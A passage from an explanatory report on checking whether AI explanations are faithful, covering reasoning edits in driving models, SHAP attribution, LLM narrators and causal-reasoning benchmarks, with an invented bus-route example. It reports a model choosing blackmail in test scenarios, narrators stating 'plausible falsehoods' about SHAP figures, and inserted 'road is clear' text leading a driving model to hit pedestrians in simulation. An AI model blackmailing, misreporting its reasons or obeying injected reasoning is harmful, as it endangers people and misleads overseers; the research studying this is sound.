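The Alpamayo results seem to contradict Mayumu and colleagues, who scored every nudge stated by Alpamayo-R1 as consistent with its trajectory. But the two studies used different rules, and different recordings from the same collection. Mayumu and colleagues give no rule for nudges, and their one-metre rule for sideways movement covers turns. Their rules take the form "if the text states this action, the trajectory must do that", so an action without a rule would always be scored as consistent. Their perfect score for lane-keeping can't be compared with the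 newer study, which left out texts about going straight.

Manalu and colleagues' rule is probably too strict for nudges. It checks which side the trajectory ends on, presumably relative to the direction the car first pointed, so it can make the error on curved roads that Yu and colleagues avoided. At 50 km/h, even a bend with a radius of two kilometres, which a driver would hardly notice, puts the car 2 metres to one side after 6.4 seconds, enough to make a one-metre nudge the other way look like a contradiction.

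Road curves may not fully explain the mismatch between stated nudges and trajectories. If the model had carried out its nudges, and roads bent left and right equally often in both groups, the "left" trajectories should have ended further left than the "right" ones. For Alpamayo 1.5, the medians differed by only 0.01 metres. But a car that nudges around an obstacle often returns to the middle of its lane, so the endpoint may also fail to show a nudge that the model carried out. Yu and colleagues found 74% agreement for Alpamayo 1.5. That figure covers all manoeuvres, not just nudges, but their annotators could see the road, so it is a better guide than 46% or 100%.

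### What a small effect can mean

If editing the stated reason barely changes the trajectory, the reason may have no influence, or the edit may have been a poor one. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this problem in text-only scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical objections. Handwritten sentences and sentences the same model had written in other contexts had little effect on how often it chose blackmail. The researchers then generated many continuations from the same point and kept those that happened to express the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

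The driving edits may have the same problem. Negation and rewriting both change the stated decision, but negation uses a fixed template, so the result may not read like the model's own text. For Alpamayo-R1, negation had an effect of 3.1% and rewriting had an effect of 14.9%, so an engineer who tried only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A small effect can also be the right response. If the edited text is "the road is clear, accelerate" and a car is standing in the lane, a good driving model should ignore the text. Nguyen and colleagues inserted text like this into Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. Without the inserted text, the model always stopped. With it, the model still stopped for a stationary car, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The simulator's images differ from the real roads NVIDIA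 trained the model on, so the effect is probably weaker in normal use. That may be partly why *CausalDriveBench* found almost no effect from contradictory rationales when the same model could rely on images or its recent motion.

A car's decisions are easier to explain when the text its language model writes controls its trajectory, but errors in that text are then more dangerous. An engineer could measure the text's influence without asking for unsafe driving by choosing scenes with two safe options, such as waiting behind a delivery van or passing it.

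Camera blanking is also an extreme comparison, since no car should drive with its cameras off, so an edit with 19.5% of its effect can still be large. That edit moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal next to a cyclist. Percentages can also rank the models differently from distances. Rewriting moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.483 metres, more than the 0.450 metres that deletion moved AutoVLA's on DriveLM, but AutoVLA has the higher percentage because blanking its cameras has less effect. And an average can hide a few large changes among many small ones, so individual scenes are worth examining.

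### The same test on Route 12

A transit agency can run this test on its assistant if the model lets it supply the beginning of an answer, which not every commercial service allows. The agency keeps the ridership table, the service standards and the manager's note the same. It replaces the rationale "because few people ride it", and has the assistant write only the recommendation that follows. Since the result is a choice of route and not a path, the agency counts how often the assistant recommends cutting Route 12. These figures are invented:

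| What the assistant receives | Runs that cut Route 12 |
|---|---|
| Its own rationale, put back unchanged | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| A paraphrase of it | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| No rationale | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| A rationale for keeping Route 12 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Only a list of route names | 2 of 50 (4%) |

The new rationale lowered the rate by 44 percentage points and the paraphrase lowered it by 4, so the effect is 40 points. Removing all the information lowered the rate by 90 points, so the scaled effect is 40 ÷ 90, or 44%. With 50 runs, chance could easily shift the 50% figure by 14 points either way. The agency would also learn that deleting the rationale changes almost nothing, as with Alpamayo 1.5.

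The replacement reason should be true, for instance that Route 12 is the only Sunday bus to the hospital. If the reason were that Route 12 is busy, the assistant could see from the boardings in the table that this is false, and would be right to ignore it.

If the assistant normally writes several sentences of reasoning, the agency could let it continue writing after the edit. It may then mention low ridership again, so somebody has to read the new text as well as the recommendation. *RFEval* (2026) uses this approach with text-only models. It adds a counter-argument to the reasoning, then checks whether the reasoning or the answer changes and whether the two still agree.

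The test can be more exact when the rationale contains a calculation. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes changing one intermediate value, working out the answer that should follow, and checking whether the model gives it. Suppose the assistant divides a $600 Sunday cost by 12 riders, gets $50 a rider, and cuts Route 12 as the most expensive route. If the agency changes the $50 to $10, the assistant should cut whichever route now costs the most per rider. Any other change in its decision would suggest that the edit had only disrupted the assistant's reasoning.

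None of these edits would show where the rationale came from. The manager's note might lead the assistant to write about low ridership, and that text might then lead to the cut. Macar and colleagues found this pattern when they gave a model hints about multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning that never mentioned the hint, pasted increasingly long portions of it into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from there. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the reasoning.

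The agency could do the same with the manager's note. Suppose the assistant recommends cutting Route 12 in 20% of runs without the note, but in 80% when the agency still leaves out the note and adds a rationale the assistant wrote after seeing it. The stated reason, "because few people ride it", would then have contributed to the recommendation, but the board still wouldn't know that the note had prompted it.

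## Measuring which inputs mattered with Shapley values

An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to every combination of the other inputs. Both the low boardings and the manager's note can therefore get credit when either alone would have been enough for the assistant to cut Route 12. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players.

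### Dividing a recommendation between two inputs

Suppose the agency runs the assistant many times with each combination of the boardings and the note. These figures are invented:

| What the assistant receives | Runs that cut Route 12 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Boardings only | 80% |
| Note only | 70% |
| Both | 90% |

Removing only the boardings from the full prompt lowers the rate by 20 points, and removing only the note lowers it by 10. These effects add up to 30 points, but the two inputs together raise the rate by 80.

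The Shapley calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. If the boardings come first, they add 70 points and the note adds 10. If the note comes first, it adds 60 and the boardings add 20. Averaging over the two orders gives the boardings 45 points and the note 35, which add up to the full 80.

The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

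Here n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that doesn't include input i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the result when only that group is available. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is what input i adds to the group. The sum covers every possible group, including the empty one.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists four properties, and only this division has all four. The values add up to the whole difference. An input that never changes the result gets zero, and two inputs that always add the same amount get equal values. Finally, if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of their values.

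Deleting the note from the full prompt lowers the rate by only 10 points, although the note's Shapley value is 35. Suppose the boardings alone had produced a rate of 55% and the note alone 45%, with the other two rows unchanged. The Shapley values would still be 45 for the boardings and 35 for the note, but deleting the note would lower the rate by 35 points. An agency that wants to know what happens without the note should test the prompt without it.

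### What SHAP computes

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this calculation to a single prediction. It divides the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model's forecasts average 25 Sunday boardings a trip across all routes, and its forecast for Route 12 is 11. SHAP might attribute −10 to last year's boardings, −5 to car ownership nearby and +1 to a stop outside the hospital, which add up to the difference of −14.

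The number of groups doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs make more than a million groups. SHAP software therefore uses sampling and shortcuts, including a fast method for models built from decision trees.

A second difficulty is that the meaning of a Shapley value depends on how SHAP leaves an input out. A forecasting model can't run without a value for car ownership, so SHAP fills in values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions. When inputs tend to rise and fall together, the choice of those cases can change the Shapley values a great deal.

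### Two inputs that move together

Suppose a model's score for low ridership equals car ownership (x₁) and ignores income (x₂):

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Both inputs are standardised, so the average district has a value of 0 and a district one standard deviation above average has a value of 1. The inputs are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.8, and Route 12's district has a value of 1 on both. Its score is therefore 1, compared with an average of 0, and SHAP divides that 1-point difference between the inputs.

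With neither input available, the expected score is 0. With car ownership available, it is 1, whether or not income is available too. The only disagreement is about the expected score when income alone is available, written v below:

car ownership = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − v)]

income = ½ × [(v − 0) + (1 − 1)]

Marginal SHAP fills in car ownership from districts of every income level, which breaks its correlation with income. The average across those districts is 0, so v = 0, and car ownership gets 1 while income gets 0. Conditional SHAP keeps the correlation by filling in car ownership only from districts with the same income. Their average is 0.8, so v = 0.8, and car ownership gets 0.6 while income gets 0.4.

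The marginal values show which inputs the model's formula uses. An auditor checking whether the agency's model uses income needs these values, which show that it does not. The conditional values show how much each fact helps someone predict the score. Income helps because well-off districts are more likely to score high, so an auditor who relied on the conditional values would wrongly conclude that the model uses income.

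*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) describes this as a dispute over whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Breaking the correlation creates combinations that hardly exist, such as a very rich district with almost no cars, and a complicated model may behave strangely on them. Keeping the correlation makes the explanation depend on which columns the analyst includes. Car ownership gets 0.6 points with the income column included but would get the full 1 point without it, even though the model is the same.

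Neither version measures what a policy would change. If a city persuaded households to give up a car, the formula would give a lower score. Whether more people would then ride Route 12 depends on whether car ownership keeps them off the bus, and the model may have learned only an association.

### Adding assumptions about causes

Heskes and colleagues developed causal Shapley values because the usual versions ignore how inputs affect each other. Their method works out what would happen if someone set an input to its value, including any knock-on effects on the other inputs. An analyst therefore has to supply assumptions about which inputs influence which. For the Route 12 score, these assumptions decide the result:

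| Assumption | Car ownership | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Income influences car ownership | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Something else, such as distance from the centre, influences both | 1 | 0 |
| Income influences car ownership, and the calculation always adds income first | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last row is an "asymmetric" version, which gives the root cause as much credit as possible. The correlation is 0.8 in all three rows, so they fit the same data and a planner can't choose between them from the ridership table.

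As a real-world example, Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, both days of about 13°C. Marginal values explained the two predictions in almost the same way, by temperature. Causal values, calculated on the assumption that season influences weather, also gave some credit to season, which distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one. That seems closer to how a person would explain the predictions, but the researchers left it to later studies to test whether causal values serve practitioners better.

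Wang, Wiens and Lundberg object that this method splits credit between a cause and its effects. In the table's first row, raising income by 1 would raise the expected score by 0.8 if car ownership changed in response, but would have no effect if car ownership stayed fixed. Income's value of 0.4 is the average of these two results and matches neither. Their alternative assigns credit to the links between inputs, so the link from income to car ownership would get 0.8 and the link from car ownership to the score would get 1. This is more informative, but it relies on the same assumptions about causes and still explains the model's score rather than the number of riders.

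### Rankings that don't predict a change

The input with the largest SHAP value does not always move the prediction most. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shifted the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked inputs by the same amount in models of house prices and wine quality. In 6% of the housing cases and 26% of the wine cases, the highest-ranked input did not move the prediction more than the lowest-ranked one. About three in ten of the inputs that SHAP rated as nearly irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the researchers' tolerance.

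Spieker and colleagues caution that such a result doesn't necessarily mean SHAP is wrong. One likely reason is that SHAP measures how far a case differs from the average, while their test measures how sensitive the model is. In a district with exactly average car ownership, the marginal value for car ownership would be 0, but raising car ownership by 1 would still raise the score by 1. So a small SHAP value is a poor reason to assume that changing an input won't matter.

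They also compared models with similar accuracy and found that the top-ranked input differed in about one in ten comparisons. An agency that replaced its forecasting model with a similarly accurate one could therefore find that its main reason for cutting a route had changed.

### Which sentences made a crash look severe

An LLM's input is text of varying length, so it has no fixed columns to fill in. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed groups of sentences instead. Their system, TrafficSafe, is Llama 3.1 further trained on crash records from Washington State and Illinois. It estimates the probability of each severity level from a description of the crash.

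The researchers sorted the sentences into 14 groups for Washington and 12 for Illinois, with topics such as driver behaviour or road conditions. In the Shapley formula, v(S) is the probability the model gives to an outcome after reading only the groups in S. Fourteen groups make 16,384 combinations for each crash, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values from a sample. In one fatal crash in Illinois, the work zone contributed 0.462 and the driver's blood alcohol 0.284. In a Washington crash with serious injuries, driver behaviour contributed 0.258, and daylight and dry roads contributed −0.009.

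Shapley values are better evidence than the model's own explanation because they come from rerunning the model that made the prediction. But a report that doesn't mention alcohol is different from one that says the driver was sober, and the model may respond to them differently. The input groups also overlap, so impaired driving can appear under both blood alcohol and driver behaviour, and its contribution is then divided between them.

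Zhao and colleagues also use the attributions to suggest mandatory alcohol testing in work zones. For serious and fatal crashes, the work zone contributed an average of 0.03 when the driver had no positive alcohol reading and 0.22 when the driver had been drinking. The model's average confidence in a severe outcome rose from 0.44 to 0.78.

These figures are weak evidence of how much such testing would help, although drink-driving is dangerous. Every record describes a crash, so the model can estimate how severe a crash is once it happens, but not how often drinking drivers crash in work zones. The researchers grouped drivers who tested at zero with drivers whom the police did not test. If the police test more often after serious crashes, a positive reading partly reflects the crash's severity. The researchers also removed many no-injury crashes to balance the data, so a confidence of 0.78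 doesn't mean that 78% of such crashes are severe.

A counterfactual test is more direct than Shapley values, and its results are easier to interpret, because each one shows how the model's output changes when a specific input changes. In *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on an LLM they had trained to identify the hazardous action behind two-vehicle crashes in Michigan. Making one driver distracted raised the probability of "general unsafe driving", and making a driver a teenager raised that of "speed and stopping violations". The second result shows what the model associates with teenagers, but it doesn't explain why any particular teenager crashed.

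### A narrator that had to guess

*RaX-Crash* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a crash in New York City will involve no injury, an injury or a death. XGBoost was right for 78.3% of 5,000 recent crashes, compared with 59.4% and 49.6% for two small language models, so the language models only write the explanation.

Zhu and colleagues tested the explanations by comparing the factors in each one with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP values for that crash. Llama 3.2 mentioned 67% of those inputs, and 57% of the factors it mentioned were among them. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 62% and 50%. The researchers take these results as evidence that the small models work well as explainers.

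However, neither narrator was given the SHAP values. According to the paper, the prompt contained a description of the crash and XGBoost's probabilities, such as 0.65 for an injury and 0.08 for a death. The narrator therefore had to infer which details had influenced XGBoost's prediction. General knowledge would often be enough to do this well, since most people would also pick out darkness, pedestrians and missing seat belts.

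The study doesn't report how a fixed list of such factors would score, so it is hard to tell what the narrators added. It also counts whether a factor is mentioned without checking whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so a narrative would get credit for presenting a factor as a cause even if that factor had lowered the risk. Across all the test crashes, the inputs with the largest average SHAP values were the number of people involved and the share of occupants ejected from a vehicle. Zhu and colleagues don't list either one among the details in the prompt.

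These narratives may be plausible, and some may be correct about the crash, but they would match how XGBoost reached its predictions only by inference or luck. XGBoost identified only about 8% of the fatal crashes, so even a faithful explanation would often have explained a wrong prediction.

### Errors in putting SHAP values into words

Giving the language model the SHAP values should improve its explanations, but it can still misreport them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how often this happens, using data from lending, employment and education. A transit agency could run the same checks on its own explanations.

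The study used 400 cases in which a model's prediction led to an unfavourable decision, such as refusing a loan, though some of the decisions were hypothetical. Five LLMs received the person's details, the predicted risk, the decision threshold and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation for the person affected. Another LLM extracted the claims from each explanation so that they could be compared with the original figures. Value accuracy is the share of input values stated correctly, such as a loan length of 48 months. Sign accuracy measures whether the explanation correctly said that each input raised or lowered the risk, and rank accuracy measures whether it put the inputs in the right order of importance.

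| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The better narrators were quite reliable, and newer models are probably even more reliable. The small models matter because an organisation may want to run one on its own computers to keep personal data private.

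In 86% of the sign errors, the explanation presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods" and identify two ways they arise.

The language model narrating the figures sometimes contradicts them to fit its own expectations. In a Saudi employment dataset, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

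In other cases, the narrator invents a reason. For a third of the students, the three largest SHAP values all pointed towards passing, but the system still assigned them to remedial classes because their predicted risk of failure exceeded its 10% threshold. An accurate explanation would have cited this low threshold. Two of the models instead described favourable facts as risks, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

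This could happen at a transit agency when a route's three largest SHAP values all raise its forecast, but the forecast still falls short of the service standard. A language model asked to explain why the route was cut might present one of the inputs that raised the forecast, such as a stop outside a hospital, as a weakness.

Narrators can also add facts that the model never used. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students in poor health and 2% of its explanations for other students. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the model had not used health.

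The errors affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o-mini gave the right sign for the most important input for 70% of men but only 37% of women, largely because more of the women had one to five years of experience. For bus routes, similar errors would probably cluster where the facts are surprising, such as a wealthy district with busy buses, so an agency that checks only a few typical routes could miss them.

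### Automated critics

Software can catch many of these errors, because the SHAP table gives it something definite to compare the text with. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested a system that works like this:

1. An LLM writes an explanation of the four inputs with the largest SHAP values.
2. An evaluator, also an LLM, lists the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each input.
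3. Ordinary code compares the list with the SHAP table.
4. The first LLM receives a list of the errors and revises the text.

The test began with 100 explanations by an older DeepSeek model, deliberately chosen as the worst of four sets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of explanations with reported errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

This basic system reports, for example, that an input has the wrong sign, but not what the sign should be. Adding a critic that spells out the correction reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's faulty explanations from 14 to 5. It increased Claude's from 3 to 8 or 9, although in some of those cases the evaluator had misread a correct text. Having five different LLMs vote on what each explanation stated reduced Claude's total in the basic system from 3 to 1.

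Adding an agent to improve the flow of the text undid most of the gains, leaving 25 to 28 explanations with errors. The agent suggested grouping similar inputs, which disturbed their order of importance, or even reversing a sign to fit common sense. An agency that wants smoother prose should therefore check the figures after editing the style.

The results depend heavily on the evaluator, which both guides the revisions and scores them. An error it can't detect would survive every round and be missing from the final count. He and Martens manually examined the explanations that still had reported errors, but not the many that passed. They cite earlier tests in which a similar evaluator missed no errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their own evaluator's extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct.

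The checks also cover only what is in the SHAP table. One explanation that passed described a football team's 22 fouls as "likely reflecting poor discipline". The table contained the number of fouls and their contribution to the prediction, but nothing about discipline. An explanation for Route 12 could give the right value, sign and rank for car ownership, then add that residents prefer to drive. The agency could tell the narrator to leave out such additions, or have ordinary code insert the figures into fixed sentences. Car ownership would then appear as the second most important input, lowering the forecast by 5 boardings a trip, with no reason given.

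## Checking claims about cause and effect

If an explanation for Route 12 adds that residents prefer to drive, comparing the text with a SHAP table can't confirm that claim about the city. Explanations of transport decisions often combine two causal claims. One is about what caused the model's decision, such as "The assistant recommended the cut because few people ride Route 12." The other is about what would happen in the city if the agency carried out the decision, such as "The cut would affect few people."

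The agency can repeatedly check the first claim with counterfactual tests, but it can't observe the same Sunday both with and without the bus.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about cause and effect into three levels, each of which needs more information than the one before:

| Level | A question about Route 12 | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
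| Association | Do routes with infrequent service have fewer riders? | A table of routes |
| Intervention | If the agency ran Route 12 more often, how many people would ride it? | An experiment, or data plus assumptions about causes |
| Counterfactual | Ridership on Route 12 fell after the agency halved its service last year. Would it have fallen anyway? | All of that, plus what else happened on the route that year |

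In Pearl's notation, P(high ridership | frequent service) is the share of frequent routes that have high ridership. P(high ridership | do(frequent service)) is the share of all routes that would have high ridership if the agency ran them all frequently.

A counterfactual question is about a particular case and keeps the other facts of that case fixed. If a factory on Route 12 closed in the same month as the service change, the average effect of halving service on other routes can't show how much of the loss the service change caused.

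The counterfactual tests in earlier sections are mostly interventions in Pearl's sense, because the tester sets an input and runs the model again. Rerunning a driving model with the same random seed comes closer to a true counterfactual because it also repeats the chance events of the original run, but no one can repeat those events in a real city.

### A gap that comes mostly from density

Everyday wording makes it easy to slip from the first level to the second. Suppose a city has 200 bus routes, half of them in dense areas and half in sparse ones:

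| Area | Service | Routes | Routes with high ridership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Frequent | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Dense | Infrequent | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Sparse | Frequent | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Sparse | Infrequent | 80 | 16 (20%) |

Altogether, 70 of the 100 frequent routes have high ridership, compared with 30 of the 100 infrequent ones. The raw gap is 40 percentage points, but within each type of area it is only 10. Most of the raw gap comes from a confounder, density, because the frequent routes run mainly through dense areas, where more people ride the bus anyway.

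To adjust for density, an analyst calculates the rate in each type of area and weights it by that area's share of all routes:

P(high | do(frequent)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

P(high | do(infrequent)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The adjusted gap is 10 points. An assistant that looked only at the totals might write, "Frequent routes are more than twice as likely to have high ridership, so running Route 12 more often would attract many more riders." The first half is correct and comes from the agency's table. The sentence may also be faithful, if the raw totals led the assistant to its recommendation. The mistake is in the word "so", because the association doesn't establish what would happen if the agency ran Route 12 more often. Someone who checked only the figures would miss this.

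The adjusted figure also depends on an assumption, that density influences both service and ridership. If frequent buses had instead encouraged developers to build apartments along those routes, density would partly be an effect of service, and adjusting for it would hide some of the benefit. The table would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true, just as the correlation between car ownership and income couldn't determine the causal Shapley values.

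### Bus counts from four American cities

Berrebi, Joshi and Watkins (2020), in *On Bus Ridership and Frequency*, found a comparable gap using weekday passenger counts from Portland, Miami, Minneapolis–St Paul and Atlanta. They estimated elasticity, the percentage change in ridership that goes with a 1% change in the number of buses. They got elasticities of 1.21 to 1.50 when they compared different stretches of route at one point in time, but 0.66 to 0.78 when they followed the same stretches over several years.

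This difference could reverse a planner's conclusion. In Portland the two figures were 1.36 and 0.72, so doubling the number of buses would multiply ridership by either 2.57 (2^1.36) or 1.65 (2^0.72). Riders per bus would rise 28% in the first case and fall 18% in the second.

Following the same stretch over time removes the influence of anything that stays constant there, such as a hospital or the street layout. The comparison between stretches had already adjusted for nearby population and jobs, so adjusting for density alone would not have been enough. Berrebi and colleagues point to causation in both directions, since planners put more buses where people already ride. *Analyzing the Impact of Service Frequency and On-time Performance on Transit Ridership* (2025), a study of Miami-Dade County, also describes this two-way causation.

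The lower estimates may also have this problem. Berrebi and colleagues suggest that Portland may have added buses to busy routes to relieve crowding. If so, rising ridership caused some of the extra service. They expect little bias over five or six years because demand changes slowly.

At three of the four agencies, ridership was most sensitive to frequency on routes with infrequent service, which is relevant to Route 12. But the estimates cover changes in weekday frequency, so they are a poor guide to the effect of withdrawing a Sunday bus altogether.

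Adjustment can also reverse the direction of an apparent effect. In *Causal Discovery and Inference towards Urban Elements and Associated Factors*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 2,167 New York census tracts. Areas with a higher median age had more population movement, but the estimated effect of age on movement was negative. The researchers used a computer search to find a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The reversal is only as reliable as that graph.

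### Asking a language model about the effects of a policy

An LLM could make such adjustments itself, but its prior associations may bias the result. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models data on a drink's health effects, presenting the same data under two names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right for two of the four combinations of name and data.

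These models are old, and models in the same study did better when they wrote and ran code than when they answered directly from the data. A planner can still easily repeat the test by replacing "frequent service" with "group A" in the table of 200 routes. If the assistant's estimate changes, the label influenced it.

Agencies often want a prediction about a policy they have no data on. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 real policies whose effects researchers had already measured. The models had to predict what would have happened without each policy. Some of the effects were obvious, such as a preschool programme improving education, while others were ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive case, Israeli daycare centres fined parents for arriving late and more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they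 could pay for.

The overall accuracy of 79.6% somewhat overstates the models' ability. For 14 of the policies, the models answered yes or no to a stated hypothesis, and the correct answer was always "no". Always answering "no" would have scored 100%, so the models' 98.7% on these questions is weak evidence of skill. For the other 26, the models chose between increase, decrease and no significant change, and their accuracy was 69.3%.

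Accuracy on those 26 hardly depended on how intuitive the true result was, at 68.2% for obvious results, 72.9% for ambiguous ones and 69% for counter-intuitive ones. However, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones, from about 70% in both groups. One interpretation is that a model's written steps often start from the common expectation and then justify it.

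The wording of the questions may also have caused errors. A model could correctly link the daycare fines to increased lateness and still answer "increase" when the question was about what would have happened without the fines. Writing out the steps could correct this mistake without making the model any better at identifying causes. The counter-intuitive group also contained only eight of the three-way questions, and three people who checked the categories agreed only moderately on which results were surprising.

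The differences between models and between prompts were larger. On the counter-intuitive three-way questions, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 43.2%. Telling the models that some analysts thought the policy had made no difference reduced accuracy across all three-way questions from 72% to 34.2%. A manager's note could have a similar effect on a forecast for Route 12. Taking the most common of ten answers barely helped with counter-intuitive results, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

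Similar surprises are possible in public transport, although none of the 40 cases concerns it. An agency might expect a charge for cancelling door-to-door rides late to reduce late cancellations, and an LLM could easily write a convincing explanation of why it would work. The daycare result is a good reason to try the charge on a small scale first.

### Active, dormant and distractor objects

A driving model's rationale can make the same kind of error about a street scene, by treating something visible as a cause. *CausalDriveBench* tests for this with 7,285 questions about 850 recorded scenes. It sorts visible objects into three groups:

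- An active object affects the car now. Removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction. A green light that lets the car proceed is active.
- A dormant object has no effect yet, but could have one within half a second through a single realistic move. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb is dormant.
- A distractor does neither, like a car parked on the shoulder.

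A rationale that cites the parked car would pass a check for invented objects because the car is real. The benchmark includes questions about that object at all three of Pearl's levels. For the green light, a model might have to identify what is associated with the car proceeding, what would change if the light turned red, or whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

These questions are about the recorded car, which a person drove. A correct answer is evidence that a model can interpret the scene, but it doesn't show that the green light influenced the model's own trajectory.

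Random guessing would score 45.8%. The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%, and four models scored below 40%. Scores can fall below chance partly because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, and because a model that tends to answer "yes" will fail questions whose answer is usually "no". On questions about two causes acting at once, three of the strongest models scored between 27% and 34%, while three of the weakest scored between 66% and 73%. These scores seem to reflect a tendency to give a particular answer more than an understanding of the questions.

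Good answers to causal questions did not go with accurate trajectories. These five models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Causal questions answered correctly | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
| InternVL-3.5 | 62.9% | 7.71 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m |

Across all 13 models, the correlation was about −0.1. With so few models, a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.6 and 0.5 would fit that result. It therefore does little to show that the two abilities are unrelated, though it is good evidence that neither score can substitute for the other.

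Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which comes from the family of models it is built on. The researchers suspect that the gap comes from training that rewarded Alpamayo for matching its trajectory to its text, which may discourage reasoning about situations unlike its usual driving. If they are right, rewarding a model for matching its actions to its words can weaken its ability to reason about causes. They did not retrain any model to test this. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to write one sentence about a manoeuvre is bad at answering quiz questions.

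In another test, models received a written description of a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and had to produce a new trajectory. Orion kept essentially the same trajectory in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its trajectory meaningfully and in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. The camera images still showed the original scene, so the test also measures whether a model will plan for something that isn't in the images.

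### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

*CausalDriveBench* also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with five conflicting rationales, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The trajectories stayed close together, even without camera images or the car's recent motion. The paper concludes that the model's trajectory planner never reads the rationale. But the reasoning-edit study by Manalu and colleagues found that edits to the reasoning had a measurable effect in the same model.

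| | *CausalDriveBench* | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 1 | 349 |
| Recordings | nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore | PhysicalAI-AV, in the model's usual format |
| New text | Five rationales for different manoeuvres | Changes to the model's own decision |
| Measurement | Visible spread between trajectories | Distance moved, minus the effect of a paraphrase |
| Result | No visible effect | 14.5% to 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras |

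Both results can be right. An average over 349 scenes can include many where the text changes nothing, and the single scene may be one of them. In that scene, a car accelerates through a green light at an open intersection, and the images strongly support driving on. Its camera images were also in a different format from the one Alpamayo usually receives. The largest average shift in the 349-scene study was 0.64 metres, which would be hard to see on a plot of a whole intersection.

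The larger study is better evidence of how Alpamayo 1.5 usually behaves, and it contradicts the claim that the rationale never matters. But the single scene shows that a rationale can have no effect on what the model does, so an engineer can't assume that the text controls the car in any particular case.

### Sending the question to a statistical program

LLMs don't have to work out causal effects themselves. In *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, Li and Ortiz (2026) use one mainly to translate a user's question for a statistical program. Their system, teLLMe, analyses traffic recorded by dashcams:

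1. Software divides the recordings into short windows and lists the weather, type of road, time and traffic density in each.
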